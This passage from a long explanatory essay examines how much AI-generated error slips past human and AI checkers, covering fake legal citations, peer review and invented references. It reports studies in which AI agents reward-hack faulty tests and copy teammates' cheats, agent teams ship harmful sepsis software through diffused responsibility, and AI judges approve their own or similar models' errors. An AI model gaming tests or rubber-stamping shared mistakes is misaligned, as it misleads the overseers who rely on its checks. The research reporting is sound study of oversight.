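Opponents find five of every six known errors in both columns, but they miss most of the errors in one column and few in the other. The total number of known errors also differs, but it can't show how many errors opponents miss unless we also know how many filings contained a fake citation.

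Macintosh Zheng (2026), in *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts*, calls this the "detection gap". He and his colleagues searched published Canadian decisions for wording that showed a judge could not verify a citation. They found 111 decisions between January 2024 and 10 March 2026, from 42 courts and tribunals, that flagged at least 211 non-existent cases. Seven of the decisions were from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 24 from the first ten weeks of 2026. In 82 of the 111, the court found or presumed that AI was responsible.

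The true number must be higher. In 54 of the decisions, the judge mentioned fictitious cases without identifying them, so the researchers could not count them all. More importantly, a citation that got past the parties, the opposing lawyer and the judge leaves no trace in any decision. Macintosh Zheng therefore describes the data as a floor with an unknown ceiling. (He is developing a commercial tool for verifying citations, so he has an interest in the size of the problem, but the logic holds regardless.)

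One entry in Charlotin's January sample shows how invented citations could go uncounted. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, a federal court in Kansas warned a man who was representing himself but did not establish whether his brief contained invented material. Charlotin's citation checker later found at least two invented items in it. Without the court's warning, the case would probably not have entered the database, and nobody would have run the check.

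The record also leaves out some of the opponents' successes. Barago advises lawyers who spot a fake citation that they can first write to the other side to ask for a correction. If the other side withdraws the citation quietly, the judge may never write about it. In the ninth case counted above, Charlotin records that defendants cited an invented Delaware ruling as the controlling authority on a point of privilege. They withdrew it without explanation when the plaintiff challenged it, and only admitted that AI had produced it when the judge ordered them to explain. If the judge had not asked, there would have been no record of the plaintiff's check. Checks in cases that settle before a ruling also go unrecorded.

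The database therefore misses errors that nobody caught and errors that opponents caught and resolved in private. Because the size of both groups is unknown, we can't tell whether the database makes opponents look better or worse at catching errors than they are. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) avoided this problem in scientific publishing by checking 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, whether or not anyone had complained about them. It estimated that papers from 2025 contained at least 146,932 invented references, only a fraction of which moderators and journals had caught. A similar audit of randomly chosen court filings, compared with the objections opponents raised in those cases, would show what share of invented citations opponents catch.

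### Real cases, wrongly described

An invented case is the simplest kind of AI citation error. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) sorts such errors from real court filings into five types. The case may not exist, its name and reference number may belong to different cases, the page number may be wrong, the quotation may be inaccurate, or the case may not support the claim.

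The last type is much harder to check. In *Jakes v. Youngblood*, a Pennsylvania federal case from 2025, a defence lawyer cited a real ruling, with a correct reference, as saying that plaintiffs must show the exact content and origin of a defamatory statement. The ruling does not say this, so only somebody who read it would find the error.

Courts record far fewer misdescribed real cases than invented ones. Of the 50 decisions in the January sample, 47 involved at least one invented case. Sixteen involved a real case wrongly described, always alongside another fault. The difference may partly reflect how closely people check. In *Landberg*, the judges read the authorities themselves and found ten citations that misstated the law and only three that seemed fictitious.

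An invented case is also strong evidence that somebody used AI and didn't check the result, which gives a judge something definite to write about. A misdescribed case could equally be the work of a careless or overeager lawyer. Opponents may catch many misdescribed cases during ordinary argument. A lawyer who replies that a ruling doesn't support the other side's claim has exposed the error, whether or not anyone suspects AI, and the judge can agree without mentioning AI. Opponents also have the most reason to check the rulings that matter most to a dispute, because they have to answer them.

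Robert reports that the number of cases per quarter in Charlotin's database fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by 23 November. Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better AI models and tools, and thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. Some of the fall may disappear as he adds older decisions. The database held about 712 entries at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government, and has grown by roughly 1,620 since. The four quarterly figures account for only 1,390 of these, so around 230 must be decisions from earlier years that he added late.

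Errors may also be shifting to kinds that fewer people notice. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court in New Orleans as saying in February that the problem now often appears as false quotations or false statements of law. If AI systems stop inventing cases but still misdescribe real ones, the count of known errors will fall faster than the actual number.

### Litigants without lawyers

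Most people who file invented citations have no lawyer. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries in Charlotin's database on 12 October, 885 from people representing themselves and 587 from lawyers. The share without lawyers was 78% in both the Canadian study and the UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession's *GenAI, Fake Law & Fallout* (2025), a review of Australian cases up to September 2025.

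*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) provisionally puts the UK figure at 64%, with lawyers responsible for 18% and the rest mixed or unclear. The tracker includes suspected and disputed errors, and Lee warns that the percentages do not show which group makes more mistakes.

Invented citations from people without legal training are a different test of opposing interests. These people may not know that AI makes cases up and may have no access to the databases that would reveal it. The only trained readers are the opposing lawyer, the judge and the judge's staff. The lawyer could easily find the fake, but may see little reason to look if the claim is weak and the other side cannot pay legal costs.

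An invented case is more worrying when a lawyer files it against someone who has no lawyer. That person has every reason to check it but may not know how, which leaves only the judge to notice. Senior lawyers can make this mistake too. In November 2026 the *Guardian* reported that a senior prosecutor for the Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes crimes in England and Wales, had cited an imaginary precedent. According to the report, quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026), the reference apparently came from an AI answer to an internet search. Two senior High Court judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory".

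## What happens when output grows faster than the capacity to check it?

Lawyers and judges can check only so many citations in a week, and an AI system can write more than that in minutes. Even if AI makes fewer mistakes, more of them can get through, because people check a smaller share of what it writes.

Suppose the river draft makes 1,000 factual claims, 5% of them wrong, and the ten delegations' experts have time to check 800 before the signing. If they pick claims at random and recognise every error they meet, they find 40 of the 50 errors and miss 10. Now suppose a better AI writes a draft with 5,000 claims, of which only 2% are wrong. The experts still check 800, so they find 16 of the 100 errors and miss 84. With *N* claims, a share *e* of them wrong, and time for *K* checks,

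errors that pass = e · (N − K)

The number of errors doubles, but the number that pass rises more than eightfold, because the share of claims checked falls from 80% to 16%. To let only 10 errors through in the longer draft, the experts would have to check 4,500 claims, or the error rate would have to fall to about 0.24%. Experts who start with the claims that affect the most water will catch more of the errors that matter than this calculation suggests. But they will also miss some errors in the claims they check, which the formula ignores.

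### Flooding the reader

A party that wants an error to pass can add volume on purpose. In the inspection game, the upstream country gained 1,000 from an undetected change and lost 4,000 if its neighbour found it, so it gained on average from cheating only when the chance of discovery was below 20%. Suppose the upstream country hides one false figure in the draft, and its neighbour can check 800 claims, which is less than 20% of any draft longer than 4,000 claims. If the draft has 1,000 claims, the neighbour finds the figure 80% of the time, and the upstream country loses 3,000 on average. If the upstream country has an AI system add 4,000 true but trivial claims, the chance of discovery drops to 16%, and the upstream country gains 200 on average.

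When output grows faster than the capacity to check it, the assumption in Gentzkow and Kamenica's theorem that nobody can drown out other people's information no longer holds. Overwhelming an opponent with documents used to take a lot of work, since somebody had to write them all. Now a page can take far more effort to read than to write. Padding works best when the false claim could be anywhere and the reader has to accept every page, so the neighbour still has some defences. It can check the figures for its own allotment first, or refuse to discuss a draft above a certain length, much as Kenton and colleagues limited their AI critic to 150 words.

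### More citations, and less familiar ones

Liu and colleagues tested whether newer models make legal citations easier to trust. They gave the same 92 requests for legal documents to eight generations of ChatGPT models, from late 2023 to late 2025, each of which was the default for free users at the time. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, which the researchers looked up in CourtListener, a free archive of American court opinions, and in Westlaw. They counted a citation as invented if the case did not exist or the reference number belonged to a different case.

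GPT-3.5 models invented about 25% of their citations, and GPT-4o models from mid-2024 invented 1.23%. The rate then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, an increase that is very unlikely to be due to chance. Newer models also put more citations into each document and chose less familiar cases. The typical case GPT-3.5 cited was a landmark with more than 500 citations, while the median for one GPT-4o model was 105. A lawyer is less likely to recognise an obscure case, and a free archive is less likely to hold it. Liu and colleagues also expect cheaper drafting to increase the number of filings, so the total work of checking may grow even if error rates fall.

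Models that can search the law as they write usually give better answers, but still imperfect ones. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) compared 33 models on questions drawn from Thai court decisions. With a search tool, 27 scored higher than from memory alone, and six scored lower. The best scored 7.78 out of 10.

A citation can point to a real source that does not support the claim. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) examined 5,140 citations by 15 models. Only 1.6% pointed to a rule that did not exist, but 45.2% pointed to a real rule that did not support the claim. GPT-5.4 did best, with 90.3% of its citations correct. An AI judge classified the citations, and its warnings agreed with those of a three-person legal team in 91% of cases. Court records from the United States and elsewhere also contain many such errors. In *Commit or Abstain?*,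 Demir (2026) reports that 933 of the 2,203 court matters in one public tracker involve a real authority cited for a point it does not support. These errors take longer to check than invented cases, so the time per check may rise even if models invent fewer sources.

### Can AI do the checking?

AI might make checking as cheap as it makes writing, but the small, inexpensive models in one test made many errors. Demir asked ten models, each costing at most 66 cents per 1,000 questions, to choose which of several holdings (statements of what a court decided) a legal passage was citing. When Demir removed the right holding, so that the correct answer was "none of these", the models still chose a wrong one 30% to 86% of the time. The most cautious model also answered "none" in 26% of the cases where the right holding was present. Larger models with more time to reason would probably do better,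 at a higher price.

Liu and colleagues built a harder test with 1,300 excerpts. They took 1,000 from appeal briefs that lawyers filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT, and inserted errors into half of them. The other 300 were statements by AI models about what a case had decided. GPT-5 worked as an agent that could search legal databases and the web in up to 30 steps. On the 390 excerpts set aside for testing, it had a recall of 84.4% and an F1 score of 55.0%.

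An *F1 score* combines recall, *R*, and precision, *P*, into one number that lies closer to the lower of the two:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Solving for precision gives

P = F1 · R / (2R − F1) = 0.550 · 0.844 / (1.688 − 0.550) ≈ 41%

which agrees with the 40.8% that Liu and colleagues report. About six of every ten warnings were therefore false alarms. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on the model Opus 4.8, had a precision of 76.1% but a recall of only 62.8%.

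About a quarter of the citations in this benchmark were wrong, far more than in a typical brief. Judging by their scores, GPT-5 flagged roughly 40% of the correct citations as wrong and Claude Code 6%. The table shows what would happen with 1,000 citations if these rates held while errors became rarer. Its figures are estimates because they assume that each warning concerns one citation.

| Citations that are wrong | GPT-5 warnings | Real errors among them | Claude Code warnings | Real errors among them |
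|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24.6% | 509 | 208 | 203 | 155 |
| 2% | 409 | 17 | 76 | 13 |
| 0.2% | 401 | 2 | 65 | 1 |

If 2% of citations are wrong, a lawyer using GPT-5 to check them would read about 23 false alarms for every real error, and would probably soon stop reading the alerts. A better drafting model makes this ratio worse, because it leaves fewer errors to find but just as many correct citations that could be wrongly flagged.

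Some false alarms come from gaps in the free databases. The test included 132 correct citations that CourtListener's lookup could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of these and GPT-5 flagged 25%. Many page numbers appear only in the commercial databases Westlaw and LexisNexis, and no model reliably caught incorrect page numbers. Commercial providers can charge up to $100 per search, so a large firm can give its AI checker better records than a person without a lawyer can. Canada avoids much of this problem with CanLII, a free database of judgments from all its courts. The river delegations would face the same inequality if only the richer ones could afford the hydrological records.

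The checker also needs the right version of a source. Akarajaradwong and colleagues found that half of 156,650 Thai court decisions cite law that has since changed. A checker that looks only at the current law may reject a citation that was correct when it was written.

Long documents are also difficult to check. GPT-5 averaged 15.3 steps per excerpt and reached its limit in 29.5% of test cases. The excerpts contain about 3.5 citations each, so at this pace the longest brief the researchers collected, with over 1,000 citations, would take more than 4,000 steps.

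Full access to the sources would not make every citation easy to check. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested 14 model configurations on legal passages, each paired with the text it cited, a different case, or another page of the same case. The models caught 93% to 100% of citations to an unrelated case, but only 37% to 61% of wrong pages in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs, because they tended to accept any page on the right topic. In court opinions, GPT-4o caught 60.6% of wrong pages but also flagged 34.9% of correct citations, while Claude Opus 4.6 caught 36.5% and flagged 4.1%. Telling models to look for support on the cited page increased both the share of wrong pages they caught and the share of correct citations they flagged.

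A wrong page number may be harmless if the ruling supports the claim elsewhere, so these results are better evidence about careful reading than about damage to a case. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave models the whole decision and asked whether it supported a claim, contradicted it or did not address it. The best models were right 97% of the time on 3,396 claims, most of which an AI model had written for the test. Missing support was harder to recognise than contradiction. If 2% of citations were unsound, a checker that was right 97% of the time on sound and unsound citations alike would raise about 49 warnings per 1,000 citations, about 19 of them real, which would be a manageable number for a lawyer to review.

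### Peer review under pressure

Scientists also depend on a limited supply of checkers. In peer review, researchers read one another's papers before a journal or conference accepts them. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, according to *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer*.

You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, model what happens when claims arrive faster than reviewers can verify them. They define *verification pressure* as

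Λ = R · C / B

where *R* is the number of claims in a given period, *C* the cost of a decisive check and *B* the reviewers' capacity. Reviewers verify everything while Λ is at most 1, and a share *q* = 1/Λ beyond that. In the river example, the pressure rises from 1.25 to 6.25, which gives the same 80% and 16% as before. An indecisive check counts as more expensive. If a simulation costs 10 but only half settles the question, *C* is 20.

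Reviewers judge the remaining papers by their appearance, such as polished writing or a small gain on a popular benchmark. The model gives the correlation between a paper's score and its true quality as

ρ = 1 / √(1 + (1 − q)² · r)

where *r* compares how much the errors in these judgments vary with how much true quality varies. If *r* is 1, the correlation falls from 0.98 when reviewers verify 80% of claims to 0.77 when they verify 16%. This formula doesn't quite match the paper's own assumption. It blends a verified and an unverified score for every paper, whereas the text describes reviewers who verify some papers and not others. In that case 1 − *q* is not squared, and the correlation falls from 0.91 to 0.74. Scores become less reliable either way.

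When output grows faster than reviewers can check it, authors shift effort from being right to looking good, because looking good helps only if nobody verifies the paper. Suppose the reward for extra work on being right starts at 10 and falls steadily to zero as the author's share of effort on it rises to 100%, while extra work on appearance always brings a reward of 12 in an unverified paper. The author then spends 76% of their effort on being right when reviewers verify 80% of claims, and none when they verify 16%. This can happen while a venue's scores still look reliable, so a venue's good reputation doesn't protect against it.

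The paper calls this collapse mathematically inevitable if capacity stays fixed while AI increases the number of claims. But capacity need not stay fixed. NeurIPS had more than 20,000 reviewers in 2025, though that number doesn't show how carefully each one read. The model also leaves out authors who care about being right, or who fear that another laboratory will fail to repeat their result. Its reviewers can't direct their checks toward the most suspicious or important papers, as real reviewers can. The model includes no data on how authors divide their effort. You and colleagues suggest raising capacity with AI tools that rerun code and test claims, instead of tools that imitate a reviewer's prose.

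### Invented references in published papers

References are a good test of the existing system because anyone can look them up. Yin audited 111 million of them. Some references matched no known title even before ChatGPT, so Yin counted only the increase since then as invented. In August 2025, invented references made up 0.39% of all references on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before review, and 1.91% on SSRN, its counterpart for social science and law. ArXiv's moderators, who do not systematically check reference lists, let through 78.8% of the invented references in submissions. In 2,241 biology papers that Yin traced from first posting to journal publication, 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published version.

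Maxim Topaz of Columbia University led a separate audit of 2.5 million medical papers, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, which found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that one paper in 2,828 contained an invented reference in 2023. The rate had climbed to one in 458 by 2025, and over the opening seven weeks of 2026 it was one in 277. The automated system was correct for about 91% of the references it called invented. Topaz's team notes that AI is not the only possible cause, since some businesses sell fraudulent papers. The University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles* reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers.

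The two audits differ greatly on how common invented references are. Topaz's team found about one in 24,000 references, while Yin estimated about one in 370 for medical papers in August 2025. The audits cover different periods, but their different methods probably explain more of the gap. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) reports that Topaz's team checked only references with an identification number, which excluded about 28 million others. Invented references are presumably more likely to lack such a number. Yin searched for titles instead, and estimated a total without deciding which individual references were invented.

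Audits of AI conferences also produce different estimates. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 invented references that the company GPTZero found in 53 papers, about 1% of the accepted NeurIPS 2025 papers it scanned. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, estimate that one in twenty papers at that conference contains at least two phantom references. Part of the gap may arise because they also count real works with badly wrong author lists, and because GPTZero had people confirm each case. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 affected papers at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference.

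Three to five reviewers had read each of the 53 NeurIPS papers. Each reviewer may have left the references for the others to check, as the volunteer's dilemma predicts, or none may have thought that checking references was part of the job. The audits can't show which explanation is right.

Software could check references cheaply. Russinovich and colleagues scanned one conference with their tool, RefChecker, for about $0.04 a paper. At that price, scanning all 21,575 NeurIPS submissions would cost less than $900. However, Badalova and Mayr tested five such tools on 104 references, 33 of which were faulty, and no tool had a precision much above 50%. RefChecker caught 32 of the faulty references but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound ones. HalluCiteChecker flagged 20 sound references and missed 15 faulty ones.

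RefChecker can't have raised false alarms at that rate in the conference audit, where it usually classed less than 1% of references as likely inventions. Russinovich and colleagues ignored small mistakes such as a wrong year or venue, while Badalova and Mayr's test included them. A checker's precision therefore depends heavily on which errors its user wants to find. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) reports that another tool flagged 94 of GPTZero's 100 invented references, but the test contained no genuine references, so a tool that flagged everything would have scored 100.

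### When checking keeps pace

If the budget is fixed, people can keep checking the same share of claims only if the cost of each check falls as fast as volume grows. If the river draft becomes five times as long, each check has to cost a fifth as much. Keeping the number of missed errors at 10 requires a slightly larger reduction, because the experts then need 4,500 checks instead of 800, and the cost of each must fall to 18% of what it was. If the error rate had stayed at 5%, they would need 4,800 checks, each at a sixth of the original cost.

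A checker that misses too many errors is inadequate even if it costs little. The longer draft has 100 errors, so a checker needs at least 90% recall to let no more than 10 through. GPT-5, with 84.4% recall, would miss about 16, even if it were free and experts examined every warning.

The experts also have limited time to examine warnings. Suppose they run an AI checker on all 5,000 claims, with the same rates as in Liu and colleagues' benchmark, and use their 800 checks to follow up. GPT-5 would produce about 2,040 warnings. The experts could examine only 800 of them and would find 33 errors, so 67 would pass. Claude Code would produce about 380 warnings, so the experts could examine them all and use their remaining checks on random claims. They would find 66 errors and miss 34. Both results are better than the 84 errors that pass without AI, but neither is close to 10. Claude Code does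 better here despite its lower recall because its false warnings take up less of the experts' time.

The condition is stricter when a sender floods the reader on purpose. If adding a claim takes less work than checking one (including time spent on false alarms), the sender can keep adding claims until the false one is unlikely to be caught. The reader then has to limit what it accepts.

In the river draft, adding up the allotments already meets these conditions, and so does confirming that a cited ruling exists, given a complete database. Deciding whether the ruling supports a clause comes close when the checker has the full text. Checking the flow forecast does not meet the conditions, because AI can rerun the calculations quickly but can't shorten the thirty-year wait for the result. If the AI system writes fifty alternative forecasts instead of one, the delegations have fifty to examine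 and must still wait thirty years to learn which was right.

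## Do checkers grow careless together?

Suppose two hydrologists each overlook a fifth of the errors in the river draft. If their oversights are independent, both will miss only 4% of the errors (0.2 × 0.2), and ten hydrologists would all miss about one error in ten million. Hospitals and airports rely on this reasoning when they have a second person repeat a check, but it fails if the checkers' oversights are connected.

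Checkers can grow careless together because they share the task or because they rely on the same machine. *Social loafing* is the drop in a person's effort when others share the task. *Automation complacency* is reduced checking of a machine because it has usually been right, and two people who have watched the same machine succeed for months may relax at the same time. Both are lapses of effort, so a stronger motive might fix them. But *correlated errors*, mistakes that several checkers tend to make on the same items, can happen even when everyone works as hard as they can. If both hydrologists learned their methods from the same flawed textbook, they may overlook exactly the same 20% of the errors, so the two together would miss as many as either would alone.

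Loafing can do as much damage. If having a partner makes each hydrologist miss 45% of the errors instead of 20%, the pair again misses about 20% (0.45 × 0.45).

### Two people and one machine

Psychologists at the Technical University of Berlin measured how much people check when someone else is checking too. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016), 36 people ran a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. They ordered chemicals, changed coolant and supervised an automated system that diagnosed the state of the reaction chambers. They could verify a diagnosis by opening two readings. Some worked alone. Others had a partner who supervised the same system, and they knew that only the pair's joint result would count.

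People working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 diagnoses, and people with a partner checked 85. Each pair together covered 125, which was not significantly more than one person alone. Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can cancel the whole benefit of a second person, but it may have cancelled only about half. Two people who each checked 112 diagnoses independently would have covered about 137, a gain of 25 over one person. The pairs gained 13, and the experiment may have been too small to distinguish that from no gain.

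The researchers wanted participants to trust the automated system, so it never failed. People working alone still checked slightly more as the session went on, while those with a partner checked slightly less. A perfect record therefore did not by itself make people complacent, at least within 48 minutes.

*Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013) found that people with a partner checked less and missed more failures, though the effect was weaker when they expected to hear how they had done individually. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) examined this in two further experiments. Participants who expected only a joint evaluation found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pairs did no better than one person. Those who expected individual feedback checked about as much as people working alone, and their pairs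 did better. The feedback was due only after the experiment, so expecting it, rather than learning from it, must have made the difference.

### One after the other

Many double checks happen in sequence, as when a second radiologist reads the same X-ray. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) summarises two experiments from 2022 in which people in a simulated plant checked quality one after the other, alongside other tasks. When second inspectors couldn't see the first inspectors' verdicts, neither group loafed. When second inspectors could see the verdicts of a highly reliable first inspector, they checked much less and missed more defects. They did not put the saved effort into their other work, so this looks less like the calculated free-riding of the volunteer's dilemma. In both experiments, the pairs still found more defects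 than people working alone.

A colleague's record seems to matter more than their reputation. In another study that Cymek describes, second inspectors who were told that their colleague was highly experienced found as many flaws as those who weren't. They could see that the colleague had caught only 66% of the flaws. A delegation that has repeatedly caught errors in public may therefore do more to make its rivals check less carefully than one that is merely rich and well staffed.

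Cymek's own 2024 experiments found little loafing. Participants searched 320 simulated mammograms for a rare target, the letter E, and had no other tasks. In the first experiment, second inspectors could not see the first inspectors' marks, and people in pairs searched as long and as widely as people working alone. Pairs found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for solo inspectors. Two independent solo inspectors would have found about 65%.

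In the second experiment, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from a partner. The marks were correct for the first three quarters of the images. The last quarter had no marks and contained nine targets. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. Only the difference between first and second inspectors was statistically significant. In the last quarter, second inspectors found 3.1 of the nine targets on average, and people working alone found 3.2. Each condition had only about 20 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest drop in effort.

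The partner can also be a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students looked for defects on images of circuit boards. About half believed that a robot arm had inspected the boards first. Its marks were correct for three quarters of the session, and then it missed five defects. On average, people who followed the robot found 3.3 of the five, while people working alone found 4.2. Both groups spent the same time, uncovered the same share of each image and said they had tried hard. *Lean back or lean in?* suggests that people who followed the robot looked at defects without noticing them.

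This result is fragile, because it is significant only on a one-sided test. The experiment also can't distinguish loafing from complacency, since the partner was a machine that had usually been right. If participants left the robot's correct marks in place, the team still found far more of the 96 defects than people working alone, about 98% compared with 80%.

In these experiments, people checked clearly less than they would have alone when they had other work to do and either shared the credit with a partner or saw a reliable colleague's verdicts. Delegates at a summit have other work. But if rival delegations keep their findings to themselves, they resemble the inspectors who couldn't see the other inspector's marks and did not slack off.

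### Teams of AI agents

AI agents also behave differently in groups. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude models to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000, but no program could do both. In some trials a single agent did the whole job, and in others an agent acting as project manager divided it among eight coders.

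With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases that the team's software caught was 59 percentage points lower than with a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models and 5 points or less for two weaker ones. Capability does not fully explain the gaps, because when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

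Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility. They had another AI model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished software, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. These three steps statistically accounted for 84% of the difference between teams and single agents on the sepsis task, but much less on the news task. The model also had access to each run's outcome, which may have biased its judgments, although it had to support each one with a quotation.

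The coders did the work assigned to them, but nobody was responsible for the result as a whole, so this is not quite social loafing. Ten delegations would fail in the same way if each verified its own allotment and nobody added up the total. The city's lawyer in *Landberg* similarly skipped citations that concerned the other defendant. Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably fix the problem, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to give one agent authority over the safety of the whole system and have the manager write down the safety requirements.

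In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how one agent's misconduct affects others. Across 17 experiments, 20,111 agents each had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that only rule-breaking code could pass. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test or report the fault. The share of agents that cheated was 7% among those working alone, 94% among those that had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, and 4% among those that had seen only honest work.

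Rejecting a cheat often did not stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the team's record copied it, even though it was nearly always marked "rejected". Warnings from honest teammates worked better. After one agent cheated, 61 of 80 others followed if nobody objected, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. But when the record had marked the cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning.

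Vaid also linked 256 agents in networks where each saw the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The spread depended on both the task and the model. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

These experiments concern cheating rather than careless checking, but they suggest that accepting a bad item can do harm beyond that one error, because others may copy it. Agents who copied often gave the acceptance as their reason. If the river commission accepts one country's inflated record of past use, the other nine may well inflate theirs too.

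Keeping checkers apart would prevent this kind of copying, and it seems to prevent loafing among human inspectors, but it would also block the warnings that helped Vaid's agents. In the basic version of the sepsis experiment, the coders could not message one another, and their teams tested the finished software less often than single agents did.

### Errors that diligent checkers share

Two checkers can fail together without seeing each other's work. If each misses a share *m* of the errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical), the share that both miss is

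m² + ρ · m(1 − m)

With *m* at 20%, this runs from 4% to 20%.

Measurements suggest that AI models often make the same mistakes, and a model checking another's output will tend to approve the mistakes they share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choices would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models agreed more, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models. It also found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for those models' accuracy.

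Kim and colleagues' 60% describes which wrong answers models give, not how often they fail on the same questions. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured joint failure directly by having AI models judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. For ten judges built from five smaller open models, the correlation was 0.21, though these judges were much less accurate.

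Hossain and colleagues convert such correlations into an effective number of independent judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This describes how much separate information *n* votes contain, not how often a majority is right. The three leading models together provide about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. The table applies both formulas to the river draft, assuming the correlations would be the same there.

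| Correlation between checkers | Errors both miss, if each misses 20% | Independent checkers that ten are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4% | 10 |
| 0.21 (smaller open models) | 7% | 3.5 |
| 0.56 (GPT, Claude and Grok) | 13% | 1.7 |
| 1 (identical) | 20% | 1 |

Adding checkers soon stops helping if their errors are correlated, because the effective number of independent checkers can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is that correlation. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models estimated quantities that are hard to look up. Their errors had a correlation of 0.59, so thirty estimates from different models were worth about 1.65 independent ones.

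Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a whole group fails. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems with open-ended answers. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 problems (5.2%), more than twice the rate implied by the pairwise correlations. They were also all wrong on 12.7% of science questions without answer choices. If every delegation's AI makes the same mistake, comparing their answers will not reveal it.

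The overlap in forecasting may matter most for the river. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and reports an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but the comparison is loose because those figures come from other research and GPT-4o is now an old model. A surprising outcome also makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Still, if ten delegations each ask a different company's AI to review the flow forecast, they should not treat ten favourable answers as ten independent confirmations.

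### Opponents who use the same AI

Suppose countries A and B both check their draft with the AI model that wrote it. Each still wants to find the errors that hurt it, and neither relies on the other to look, but they may not be able to see those errors. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), AI models judged answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. Every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of other models. Different systems can also approve one another's fabrications, as the lawyer in *Noland* learned.

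When checks miss too many errors, the motive to check can eventually weaken as well. In the example of the two countries, each expects to lose 25 through errors against it, and a check costs 10, so checking is worthwhile only if it catches at least 40% of those errors. If a different model would catch 80% and the model that wrote the draft catches 30%, checking with the different model saves 20 on average, while checking with the same one saves 7.5, which is less than the check costs. A country that knows this will switch models or stop checking, but one that doesn't will pay for the check, find nothing and sign with more confidence than before.

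Which shared blind spots matter depends on whom the error hurts. Only B will report an error that hurts only B, so it matters whether B's checker shares the blind spots of the AI that wrote the draft, and A's checker is irrelevant. Any of the ten delegations might report an error that hurts them all, such as one in the flow forecast, so it also matters whether their checkers tend to miss the same errors.

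Switching models helps somewhat. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), a strong second model found 58% of factual errors, compared with 48% when the same model did the review. For inconsistencies, the figures were 53% and 37%. On code, the second model found slightly more errors but raised more false alarms and did worse overall.

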